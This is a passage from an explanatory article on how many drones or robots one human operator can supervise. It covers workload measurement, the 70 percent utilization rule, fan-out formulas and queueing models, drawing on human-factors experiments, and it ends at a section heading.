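# How Many Autonomous Vehicles Can One Person Supervise? The Human Factors Evidence

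## What does it mean for one person to supervise many machines?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes occasionally while a computer controls the machine from moment to moment. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, as do control room staff at nuclear power stations. For decades, researchers have also studied a harder version of the job, in which one operator supervises several drones, ground robots or missiles at once. An operator supervises the vehicles directly, while a commander directs a force through operators or software. The practical question is how many vehicles one operator can supervise before performance suffers.

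Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe supervisory control as an intermittent exchange in which the operator gives commands to a computer and receives feedback from it, while the computer controls the vehicle. One person can supervise more than one vehicle because the gaps in this exchange leave attention free for the others. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five roles, which Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) set out in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result for next time. The roles can repeat throughout a task, and the quality of the planning and instruction affects how much the operator has to monitor and intervene later.

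### One watch with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used a simulator to put people in this position. (A UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone.) One operator supervised four identical drones, which flew independently and had to destroy a set of enemy air defence targets on a tight schedule. One screen showed a map. Another showed a chat window, messages from the drones and the schedule, which three of the four versions of the display presented as a coloured timeline. Cummings and Brzezinski, describing the same simulator, say the timeline covered the next 15 minutes.

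In this simulator, the drones take off with routes and targets that planners have already set, so the operator first checks the plan for problems. For example, two drones may be due over their targets at about the same time. Each strike has a set time window, because friendly forces may be in the area at other times, so the operator asks to have one of the windows moved. A request made at least 15 minutes before the deadline is almost certain to succeed, but one made just before it has no chance. The operator then monitors the drones by looking from one drone's row on the timeline to the next.

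A superior sends a chat message with a question about the situation. While the operator is answering, a new threat area appears on the map, across the second drone's route. The operator adds a waypoint to take the drone around the threat, checks that it will still reach its target in time, and goes back to the timeline. The other three drones have kept flying in the meantime, and one may have reached its target and be waiting for an order.

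Chen and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which instant messages drew operators away from monitoring a set of simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the operators had a poorer grasp of the situation when they returned.

The operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment coped in the quieter sessions, which had seven unexpected events in half an hour. The busy sessions had 13, some in clusters of two or three within a minute, and some operators fell behind. One man tried to attend to all four drones and left one circling at a target for nearly five minutes before he realised it had stopped following the plan. He missed six targets. Another operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three. The experiment had only 12 participants, and the simulator ran about four times faster than real time, so these two cases illustrate overload but are weak evidence of how often it would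 happen on a real mission.

Nobody could do this job while flying each drone by hand. Cummings and Mitchell describe the work as nested loops. The innermost loop is keeping the aircraft stable and in the air. The next is navigation, which covers waypoints, arrival times and areas to avoid. The outermost is managing the mission and the payload, meaning the sensors or weapons on board. Checking the aircraft's health is part of all three. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it, so a person who has to fly must put flying first and can give navigation and targets only the attention left over. Flying is also continuous, so a pilot who turns away for a minute to reroute a second aircraft stops flying the first for that minute. In the experiment, software handled the innermost loop completely and helped with navigation, so the operator could spend most of the watch on the outermost loop.

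### Workload, awareness and the right to say no

The psychological concept of workload helps describe what happened to the man with the circling drone. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to that person's capacity. Rerouting one drone, for example, is easy in a quiet minute but hard when two other drones need decisions in the same minute. Cummings and colleagues borrow a curve that the psychologists Yerkes and Dodson published in 1908. On this curve, performance is best at a moderate level of demand and falls when demand is higher or lower, so an operator with almost nothing to do can also perform poorly.

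Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. Researchers usually follow the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. With the circling drone, the operator would need to see that its symbol has stopped moving along the route, understand that it has dropped out of the plan, and foresee that it will be late for its next target. An operator can do the first and still fail at the others.

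Two other terms describe whether a machine needs human approval to act. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the human approves. Under management by exception, it announces an action and carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time. The American Patriot air defence system offers both. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In its automatic mode, according to Cummings and colleagues, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Cummings and Mitchell's simulator also used a version of management by exception, in which a box appeared up to 30 seconds before a drone armed or fired its weapon so that the operator could stop it.

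The two modes are adjacent on a longer scale of levels of automation, and on paper the difference between them is small. If the operator does nothing, the drone waits under consent but fires under exception. With one drone, an operator who does nothing has probably decided not to act, but with four, the operator may have been looking at another drone.

### Independent vehicles, teams and swarms

A claim that one person can control ten drones means little unless we know how the drones relate to each other. Cummings and Mitchell's four drones were independent. Each had its own route and targets, and the operator had to divide attention among them. Adding a fifth would add roughly one more drone's worth of checking and rerouting.

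In a team of coordinated vehicles, the tasks depend on each other. For example, one drone may find a target that a different type of drone has to reach before the target moves, so a delay to either upsets the plan for both. Software usually does much of the scheduling, and part of the operator's work becomes judging the plans it proposes. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports an experiment in which one operator supervised a network of dissimilar vehicles while the software replanned at three different rates. Each new plan gives the operator something more to consider, and *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) summarises the experiment as showing that rapid replanning can raise the operator's workload enough to make the whole system perform worse.

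A swarm is a large group of vehicles that coordinate among themselves and take orders as a group. The operator might tell the swarm to search a valley, and the drones would divide the area among themselves. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system meant to work this way. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes it as drones working collectively under a single operator. In principle, the number of orders need not grow with the number of drones, and a swarm of 50 could be less work for its operator than four independent aircraft. The number of vehicles one person can supervise under one arrangement therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

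The three are often called by the same name. In their introduction to the work of a NATO task group on the supervisory control of uncrewed vehicles, Draper and van Breda list 15 technology demonstrations from eight countries. These include French work on drone swarms, Swedish work on how an operator switches between ground robots, and a Canadian project in which several crew members controlled a single aircraft.

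### Why armed forces want fewer people per drone

That Canadian project is closer to how large military drones have usually worked. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) lists 14 pilots and 14 sensor operators for four aircraft, along with 77 maintenance staff, a video crew of 30 and others. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, published when the US Air Force still flew the Predator, gives about 170 people for one combat air patrol of Predators or the newer Reapers. The figure for the high-flying Global Hawk was about 260, including about 160 imagery analysts.

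Porat and colleagues write that managers want to reverse the ratio because fewer operators need less training and cost less. People have also been hard to find and keep. In 2020 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the Air Force set up better measures of its progress in recruiting and retaining enough drone personnel. A single operator can now control up to three Reapers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. But the staffing figures show that such a change leaves much of the work in place, because three aircraft flown by one pilot still need maintenance, and somebody or something still has to look at three streams of video.

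The number of small, cheap drones creates pressure for one person to supervise many of them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a single competition. They will not all fly at once, but a force that wants to use such drones in large numbers cannot give each one its own crew. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet as a coordinated team. The department reasons that good vehicles will not bring an advantage unless troops can use them together (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

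The most ambitious version of this thinking is mosaic warfare, a concept from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Many small, mostly uncrewed units would replace some of today's large ships, aircraft and formations, and software would combine and recombine them for each task. In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) describe the underlying principle as human command and machine control, in which a commander chooses the approach and assigns the tasks, and a control system works out which available units could carry them out and how.

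### Why "how many?" has no single answer

Fan-out is researchers' term for the number of vehicles that one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Porat and colleagues recall that Hancock and others asked in 2007 what this number was and immediately answered that it depends.

What it means to supervise many machines depends first on the person's tasks. Porat and colleagues found that an experienced military operator could supervise up to 15 drones when the job was to monitor their health and status, but could control only three when it included running the mission and the payload.

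Autonomy matters because each nested loop that software takes over frees attention for other vehicles. Chen and colleagues note that in many cases, the more manual work a system demands, the fewer vehicles a person can supervise well. The display can matter as much. At the start of Porat and colleagues' project, five operators each checked five simulated drones against a paper list, comparing 13 readings per drone and seeing only one drone's readings at a time. Each drone took about five minutes, so a full round would have taken about 25, and a fault that arose just after a check could have gone unseen until that drone's next check. The researchers then gave the same operators a form that marked faults in orange and red. The figure of 15 drones assumes a moderate level of automation and would be unrealistic with the paper list.

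The number of vehicles one person can supervise also depends on what level of performance is acceptable. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people could supervise four drones in the quiet sessions. In the busy sessions, the better of the two operators described above still missed three targets, and the participants together destroyed seven targets in error, compared with one in the quiet sessions. A commander might accept a few late arrivals on a photographic mission but no wrong targets on a strike, and the same operators would then have a different limit for each mission.

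The last consideration is whether operators work alone or in teams. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey had teams supervise 24 search and rescue robots, with members either sharing all the robots or each supervising a separate group. Dividing 24 by the size of the team gives a ratio, but that ratio doesn't account for the help team members gave each other. Porat and colleagues compared teams with single operators who had the same number of vehicles. The teams generally did better, but single operators had the advantage when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped, because teams then had to spend effort on coordination.

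John Senders, replying to Hancock and colleagues, went further. He argued that the ratio of drones to operators becomes irrelevant if the whole team is treated as a single flexible system, and that researchers should study the individual only where the individual is the bottleneck. The man with the circling drone was such a bottleneck, since nobody was beside him to notice that it had stopped.

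## How do researchers measure an operator's workload and spare capacity?

To find out whether the operator is the bottleneck, researchers have to measure how hard the person is working and how much more work they could take on. The mission score doesn't show either, because two operators may both destroy every target on time while one has attention to spare and the other is close to missing something.

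Workload has also been hard to define. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US National Academies book on air traffic control, reports that different authors have used the term for the demands of a task, the effort a person makes to meet them, the resulting performance, and the body's response. The main measures differ along similar lines, so a researcher's choice of measure partly determines what "workload" means in a study. Rating scales record how hard the work felt, secondary tasks test how much attention is left over, utilization measures busy time, and sensors detect changes in the body.

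### Asking the operator

Researchers most often measure workload with questionnaires such as NASA-TLX. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a review of about 100 papers for the US aviation regulator, lists NASA-TLX among the most frequently cited measures but warns against relying too heavily on subjective assessments.

NASA-TLX stands for Task Load Index. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published it in 1988. After a session, the operator rates six aspects of the work from 0 to 100. The operator then looks at the six in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times an aspect is picked becomes its weight. Suppose an operator has just spent half an hour with four simulated drones and gives these answers:

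| Subscale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Bodily activity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | How well it went (higher is worse) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the operator had to work | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 50 | 1 | 50 |

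The products add up to 990, and dividing by 15 gives a score of 66. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which would give the same operator a score of 52.

NASA-TLX is cheap and needs no equipment, and it can show that one display felt harder to use than another. But operators rate their workload from memory, and the result is one number for the whole session. If workload was very high for two minutes of a half-hour session, the score won't show when that happened and may hardly reflect it. People also use the scale differently, and it has no set score above which workload is too high.

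Researchers can measure workload closer to when it occurs by asking for brief ratings during the task. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, did this during a field exercise with a large robot swarm. About every ten minutes, an experimenter said a word such as "cognitive" and the swarm's commander answered with a number from 1 to 7. Each question still interrupts the work, and a seven-point scale is coarse. The two commanders also disagreed about what made the job demanding. One gave visual demands 35 percent of the total weight and physical demands 5 percent, while the other gave them 20 and 15 percent, so the same ratings would have produced different overall scores for each commander.

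### Giving the operator something else to do

A secondary task tests spare capacity more directly. The operator does the main job and, whenever there is time, answers an extra question or responds to a signal. If answers take 5 seconds in a quiet period but 20 seconds in a busy one, the main job is probably taking up most of the operator's attention in the busy period.

Chat questions are a convenient way to measure workload, because many real operators have to answer them anyway. Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone simulator includes such questions, sent as messages from a superior. The software can log when each question appeared, when the operator replied and whether the reply was correct, and the operator need not know about the measurement.

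The method depends on operators treating the messages as less important than the drones. Some operators answer a superior at once and let a drone wait, so they appear to have spare capacity. The messages can also make the main task harder, as the Tomahawk experiment described earlier suggests. A slow reply may mean that the operator is overloaded, did not notice the message, or is bored and looking elsewhere. Researchers therefore need to look at performance on the main task alongside response times.

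### Utilization and the 70 percent rule

Utilization is the share of time on duty that an operator spends actively working on tasks. If an operator spends 21 minutes of a 30-minute session rerouting drones, checking targets and answering messages, utilization is 70 percent. The measure is objective, and a simulator can calculate it continuously from its logs, but it captures mental work poorly. An operator who stares at the map for a minute, trying to work out why a drone has stopped, may count as idle.

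Researchers often say that performance degrades when utilization goes above about 70 percent. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) traces the figure to three studies. In 1978 David Schmidt modelled air traffic controllers as a queue and found that the average delay to tasks rose rapidly as utilization went from 65 to 75 percent. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain found that operators redirecting simulated cruise missiles performed significantly worse above 70 percent. A 2010 experiment by Cummings and others, in which operators worked with planning software to control several drones, gave a similar result. Cummings was the lead author of both later studies, and Schmidt's study concerned a different job.

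Queueing theory helps explain why delays grow so quickly. In the simplest textbook queue, where requests arrive at random and take varying times to handle, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is

wait = average task time × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization).

With tasks that take 20 seconds on average, the wait is 20 seconds at 50 percent utilization, 47 seconds at 70 percent, 80 seconds at 80 percent and three minutes at 90 percent. The wait grows faster as utilization rises, with no abrupt change at 70 percent. The highest acceptable utilization depends on how long a drone can wait.

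Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment with 28 students who had no air traffic control experience. The students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, with breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds between stretches of work. The researchers calculated utilization from the start of each break, so it began low and climbed to 90 percent as the students worked. Errors increased roughly linearly with utilization. On the fitted line, the error rate rises from about 28 percent at 33 percent utilization to about 36 percent at 90 percent, with no sudden drop in performance at 70 percent. The pattern of breaks made no significant difference, and the effects did not build up over sessions of up to 20 minutes.

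This is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks, because the experiment did not compare moderately busy sessions with very busy ones. Every session averaged 90 percent utilization. The experiment does show that sessions with the same average can have different patterns of work, which matters if software is supposed to step in at the right moment.

*Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment with 74 participants in which vehicles waited longer when operator utilization was higher, because operators were less efficient at switching their attention to the vehicles that needed it. Designers have good reason not to plan for operators to be busy nearly all the time, and 70 percent utilization is a sensible starting point. But the evidence doesn't establish that figure as a limit for every task, and an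 operator at 65 percent could still struggle if three drones need help at once.

### Signals from the body

Bodily signals are useful because researchers can record them continuously without asking the operator anything. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that the NASA-TLX questionnaire is retrospective, so it can't be used to adapt a system in real time. This is one reason researchers have turned to physiological measures.

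Heart rate variability, the small variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to fall when mental effort rises. A chest strap can measure it, but it also responds to exercise, breathing and stress. Pupils widen as cognitive and visual workload increase, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning for Estimating Workload* (2024), but they also widen in dim light, so a change in screen brightness can look like a change in workload.

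Two other methods measure brain activity. Electroencephalography, or EEG, uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up electrical rhythms, some of which strengthen or weaken as a task gets harder. It responds quickly, but blinks and jaw or head movements also produce electrical signals. Near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through the forehead and measures how much comes back, which depends on the oxygen in the blood underneath. Blood flow lags several seconds behind brain activity, so this method is better at tracking sustained demand than sudden spikes.

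These limits matter more outside the laboratory. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Estimating Workload* rules out EEG and fixed cameras for teams working in unstructured, changing surroundings, and favours wearable sensors such as heart-rate monitors. Even a wearable eye tracker can be impractical, as Adams and colleagues found when theirs would not fit under the commander's virtual reality headset.

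### How several signals become one workload score

A single signal is easy to misread, and a person may have one kind of capacity left but not another. An operator listening to a radio call can still look at a map, for example, but can't easily follow a second call. Jamison Heard and Julie Adams developed an algorithm that estimates five components of workload separately and then combines them. Adams and colleagues describe the version they used in the field.

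The commander wore a chest strap and a microphone, and a noise meter stood on the table. The sensors fed the components as follows:

| Component | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Heart rate, heart rate variability, changes in noise level |
| Physical | Heart rate, breathing rate, posture |
| Auditory | Changes in noise level |
| Speech | Speech rate, loudness, pitch, whether the person is speaking |
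| Visual | Normally an eye tracker; in this case, an average from a task model |

The software takes 30 seconds of each measurement and calculates its average, how much it varies, and whether it is rising or falling. The trend matters because a heart rate that has been steady at 90 all morning means something different from one that has risen from 70 to 90 in half a minute. A separate neural network estimates each component of workload from these figures. Every five seconds, the software adds the estimates with equal weight and scales the total to a score from 0 to 100. In earlier work, Heard and colleagues set the thresholds at 25 or below for underload and 60 or above for overload.

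The researchers trained the networks to estimate workload from sensor readings, using values from IMPRINT Pro, a tool for modelling human tasks, as the correct answers. To build a model, an analyst lists when each task starts and stops and assigns it a value for each kind of demand. A conversation, for example, counts as 4.0 for speech. The overload threshold of 60 matches the one in IMPRINT Pro. The tool has no threshold for underload, so Heard and colleagues derived theirs, 25, from their own models and earlier results. A score above 60 therefore means that the readings resemble those the models associate with overload, not that anyone saw performance break down at that point.

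Missing data can also change whether a score counts as overload. When a component is missing, the researchers add its average value from the model to the measured total, divide by the model's maximum of 70.4 and multiply by 100. Suppose the measured components add up to 28 and the visual average is 10. The score is 54, which is normal. If the true visual demand were 15, the score would be 61, which is overload. In the field exercise, the visual value was a constant, although the commander worked inside a virtual reality display. The noise meter also kept failing. Even on the five shifts when it worked part of the time, only 22 percent of the readings were usable, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average.

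### When the measures disagree

During one two-hour shift in the same exercise, the algorithm's workload estimates disagreed with the commander's own ratings. At 10:43 the algorithm's estimate was 60.6, just into overload, while the commander's ratings came to 39. At 11:55 the estimate had fallen to 45, but the commander's rating was 53, the highest of the shift. The 13 pairs of values that Adams and colleagues published for the shift have a correlation of about −0.6, so the commander tended to report more workload when the algorithm estimated less. The two scales are built differently, which could explain a constant gap between them but not the negative correlation.

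Neither the workload estimates nor the commander's own ratings are clearly the right measure. Visitors were watching the first part of the shift, and the commander reported high stress. At 10:00 the estimate for physical workload alone was 61, although the commander wasn't active enough to justify it. Adams and colleagues attribute this to stress, which raises heart rate and breathing rate. The commander's ratings, however, were low during a period of intense activity, and they may have risen later partly because of tiredness, since reported fatigue went from 18 to 67 over the shift.

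A claim that an operator's workload was "acceptable" is therefore hard to assess unless the researchers say which measure they used, where the threshold came from, and what period the score covers. This shift averaged about 50, well within the normal range, but included more than three and a half minutes of continuous overload. A score in the normal range also does not show that the operator could have handled five more drones or a sudden failure. To test that, researchers would have to add the drones or the failure, or at least use a secondary task.

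### Using workload to trigger help

Software that can estimate workload during a mission can also respond to it. Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adaptive automation. A closed-loop system monitors the operator's bodily signals or performance and takes over more of the work when workload seems too high. An open-loop system predicts workload from the task, without measuring the operator. For instance, it might hold back minor requests when several drones are already waiting.

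Heard and colleagues tested a closed-loop system in 2020. Participants supervised one simulated aircraft using a version of NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a standard laboratory test. They kept a marker on target, watched gauges, managed fuel and answered radio calls, walking between several monitors to do so. The multi-dimensional algorithm estimated their workload, and the system changed its level of autonomy or the way it interacted with them. Adams and colleagues report that it chose appropriate levels and that overall task performance improved. This is encouraging, but handling four tasks for one aircraft is different from supervising many aircraft. Extra automation can also raise scores regardless of when it is given, so the best test of the sensors is to compare this system with one that gives the same amount of help at times unrelated to workload.

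The idea is less developed for swarms. Hunt and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Abioye and others to adapt a swarm's interface using near-infrared spectroscopy.

Timing is difficult for any closed-loop system because an estimate based on the last 30 seconds describes past workload, and the busy moment may have passed by the time help arrives. If the link is also slow, the system can switch help on and off after every peak.

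Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, tried to forecast workload one, two and four minutes ahead instead. They used the same kind of test with 64 participants, who wore a chest strap, an eye tracker, motion sensors and armbands. The demands changed every seven and a half minutes. Forecasts one minute ahead, based on the previous four minutes of estimated overall workload, had a correlation of 0.68 with the reference values, compared with 0.54 for assuming that nothing would change. For four minutes ahead, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.14. With only two minutes of history, the correlation for the four-minute forecast fell to 0.26. Including all the components of workload cut the history needed for a usable two-minute forecast from four minutes to 30 seconds.

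Four minutes would be enough time to reassign some drones or bring in a second operator. But the reference values came from IMPRINT Pro, so the forecasts predict a task model's output, not when a person will start making mistakes. The regular changes in demand may also have made forecasting easier, because a forecasting model with several minutes of history can learn a pattern that a real mission wouldn't have.

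*Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) estimates speech workload from recorded audio, because an earlier version of the algorithm used a preset model that ignored differences between people. It also examines whether the method works for other groups of people and other ways of working with robots.

Workload estimates may also need to account for what the operator has just been doing. In Hunt and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people tended to rate a swarm as more demanding if they had just watched a slightly larger one, even though their accuracy barely changed. Software that withdraws help as soon as the number of drones falls might do so too early.

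## How do models predict the number of vehicles one person can handle?

A designer can't tell how busy an operator would be with eight drones just from knowing how busy they are with four. The designer could build the eight-drone system and test people on it, but would have to test again after each change to the drones or the display. A model gives an estimate with less work. The simplest model divides one length of time by another, while the most elaborate ones simulate thousands of missions on a computer.

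### The fan-out formula

The basic formula comes from computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with what happens when a user ignores a robot. It usually makes progress for a while and then gets stuck or goes the wrong way. Neglect time is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back. Together they give the share of the operator's time that one vehicle takes up:

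attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time).

Suppose a drone can fly for 270 seconds on its own and then needs 30 seconds of attention. It takes up 30 seconds in every 300, or a tenth of the operator's time, so one operator could in principle look after ten such drones. Fan-out is one divided by attention demand, which simplifies to

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10.

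Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the "+ 1" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. While the first drone flies alone for 270 seconds, the operator has time for nine 30-second interactions, each with a different drone. The "+ 1" counts the first drone, for a total of ten. The first drone needs attention again just as the operator finishes with the tenth, so it would have to wait if there were an eleventh.

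Researchers have to measure both times. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students drive a simulated robot through mazes and interrupted them for set periods with other tasks, such as mental arithmetic. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40 percent of its capacity. Robots that the students steered by joystick or directed one junction at a time had stopped or nearly stopped. The neglect time therefore depends on the lowest performance the researcher will accept. If 40 percent is acceptable, the students could leave the waypoint robot for 30 seconds. A stricter standard would shorten its neglect time and usually lower its fan-out.

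Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested a similar formula, which divides a robot's activity time by the interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, whether or not the user is watching. If the drone in the example keeps working while the operator interacts with it, its activity time is 300 seconds and the answer is again ten. If it must hover until the operator finishes, its activity time is 270 seconds and the answer is nine.

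In Olsen and Wood's tests, groups of eight people raced to search simulated mazes for cash prizes, and each person had 18 robots available. The least capable robots stopped at any obstacle, better ones bounced off, and the best planned a way round. In the mazes with fewer obstacles, people kept an average of 1.8 of the least capable robots active, 3.4 of the better ones and 9.1 of the best. Activity time rose almost in proportion to the number of active robots, so dividing it by that number gave an interaction time of about 3 units for every type. This is what the formula implies, because all three types had the same controls. But the researchers had no direct way to measure interaction time, so the result is better evidence that the formula is consistent with itself than that it is right.

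Another of their tests showed a weakness in the formula, which treats interaction time as a fixed property of the vehicle and its controls. When they made the bouncing robots faster, people could keep fewer of them going, and the calculated interaction time fell from 3.5 to 2.5. Olsen and Wood think this happened because people spend part of every interaction checking all the robots, choosing one and remembering what it was doing, and there is less to check and remember when fewer robots are running. Interaction time therefore depends partly on the number of vehicles.

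### Adding the time that vehicles wait

The basic formula has no place for a drone that needs help and isn't getting it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this wait time, which has two main causes. The operator may be busy with another drone, so that the second drone has to queue. Or the operator may not have noticed the problem, which Cummings and Mitchell call a wait due to loss of situation awareness. A drone also waits while the operator works out a solution and enters it, but they count that as part of interaction time. The revised formula is

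fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1.

If each drone in the example waits 60 seconds for the operator, fan-out is 270 ÷ (30 + 60) + 1 = 4, down from 10. The drop is this large because the wait is added to only 30 seconds of interaction time, which triples the divisor. Taking 60 seconds off the neglect time instead would reduce fan-out only to 8.

The revised formula treats the time a drone spends waiting as time the operator has used up. This is reasonable when the operator has failed to notice a problem, because the operator had attention to spare and didn't give it to the drone. It is harder to justify when the drone is queueing, because the operator is then busy with another drone, and the formula has already counted that time as the other drone's interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction,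 but the double counting could push it below the number of drones that people can manage.

### Who waited in the four-drone experiment, and why

The data for the revision came from the four-drone experiment described at the start, in which one man left a drone circling for nearly five minutes. The 12 participants, ten men and two women, had an average age of 26. Nine were serving officers or officer cadets and nine had some flying experience, but none had operated drones on real missions. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, they had to complete a practice mission with no more than two planning or targeting mistakes. Each then did one quiet session and one busy one.

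Cummings and Mitchell gave the participants four different levels of decision support, with three people at each level:

| Level | What the operator got |
|---|---|
| Manual | A table of times and places, with the next expected action for each drone |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | The timeline, with future bottlenecks highlighted and a suggested change to the schedule |
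| Superactive | The timeline, with software that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

The simulator's logs recorded when a drone needed help and what the operator was doing with the mouse. If the operator went straight from one drone to the next, the researchers counted the second drone's delay as queueing. If a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, they counted the delay as a loss of situation awareness. Typically, the operator had forgotten to arm and fire, which left a drone circling, or had let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away.

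Most of the waiting occurred because operators had apparently not noticed a problem. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction and 35 seconds for queueing, and made up 63 percent of all waiting in the quiet sessions and 72 percent in the busy ones. They varied widely between operators, with a standard deviation of 240 seconds. The method may overstate them, because an operator who had seen a problem and was thinking about it without touching the mouse would look the same in the logs as one who had missed it.

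Putting the measured waits into the revised formula lowered predicted capacity in the busy sessions by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the decision support. The reduction was 36 percent even with the superactive version, whose software did the arming and firing. Operators using it could still fail to notice that a drone had a new threat in its path or would arrive late.

The active version worked badly in the busy sessions, although it seems the most helpful of the three that left the firing to people. Its suggestions solved one scheduling conflict at a time and sometimes created another. Operators became absorbed in improving the schedule, lost track of the drones and then faced several difficult problems at once late in the session. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that these operators weren't effectively controlling even the four drones they had.

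The experiment measured waiting times only with four drones, so the 36 to 67 percent is a change in the number of drones a formula predicts one person can manage, not in the number people were observed managing. Cummings and Mitchell caution that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalise. With three people per display, one poor performer could account for much of the difference between displays. The large share of unnoticed problems is better supported, since it appeared in both the quiet and the busy sessions, but Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the specific figures to other kinds of work.

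### The operator as a server in a queue

Both fan-out formulas use average times, as if no two drones ever needed help at once, but in practice requests bunch up. Queueing theory can account for this by treating the operator as a server and the drones as customers. In the textbook queue used earlier to explain the 70 percent rule, new customers keep arriving at the same rate however long the line is. An operator with ten drones has only ten possible customers, and a drone that is already waiting can't join the line again, so new requests arrive more slowly as the line grows. Engineers call this the machine repair problem, after a mechanic looking after a room full of machines.

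The example fits this model if both times are assumed to be exponentially distributed. Each drone then flies for 270 seconds on average before it needs help, but many need it sooner and a few go much longer. The operator takes 30 seconds on average to help, and this time varies in a similar way.

Take seven drones. When none of them needs help, any of the seven could be the next to ask, so requests arrive at a rate of 7/270 per second. When one needs help, the operator clears the problem at a rate of 1/30 per second. Over a long watch, the situation must change from no drones needing help to one as often as it changes back. One drone needing help is therefore 7/270 ÷ 1/30 = 7/9 as likely as none. By the same reasoning, two are 6/9 as likely as one, three are 5/9 as likely as two, and so on. Giving "none" a value of 1 and adding up all the possibilities gives

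1 + 0.778 + 0.519 + 0.288 + 0.128 + 0.043 + 0.009 + 0.001 = 2.766.

With seven drones, the operator is free only when no drone needs help, which is 1 divided by the total of 2.766, or 36 percent of the time. The operator is busy the other 64 percent. Each time a drone is added, the new total is the previous total times the new number of drones, divided by nine, plus one. The total is about 3.46 for eight drones, 4.46 for nine and just under 6 for ten. The operator is therefore busy about 71 percent of the time with eight drones and 83 percent with ten.

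These figures give the waiting times. An operator who is busy 83 percent of the time and spends 30 seconds on each request finishes one every 36 seconds. With ten drones, each drone gets help about every 361 seconds. It flies alone for 270 of those seconds, gets help for 30, and waits for the other 61.

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait | Drones waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 11 seconds | 0.1 |
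| 7 | 64% | 29 seconds | 0.6 |
| 8 | 71% | 38 seconds | 0.9 |
| 10 | 83% | 61 seconds | 1.7 |

A designer who wanted to keep the operator busy less than 70 percent of the time would stop at seven drones, three fewer than the basic formula allows. The drones are the customers in this queue, and their limited number shortens the wait. At 83 percent utilization, the average wait is one minute here, compared with about two and a half minutes in the textbook queue, which assumes an endless supply of customers.

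The table also shows a problem with the revised fan-out formula. With ten drones, queueing alone produces the wait of about 60 seconds that cut fan-out from ten to four. With four drones, the wait would be only 11 seconds, and the formula would then give between seven and eight drones. The formula's answer therefore depends on how many drones the operator had when the wait was measured. It matches the operator's actual number of drones at about six, where the average wait is 22 seconds and the formula gives 6.2. Even that figure assumes that the operator notices every problem immediately.

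### What the Navy's "vacations" add

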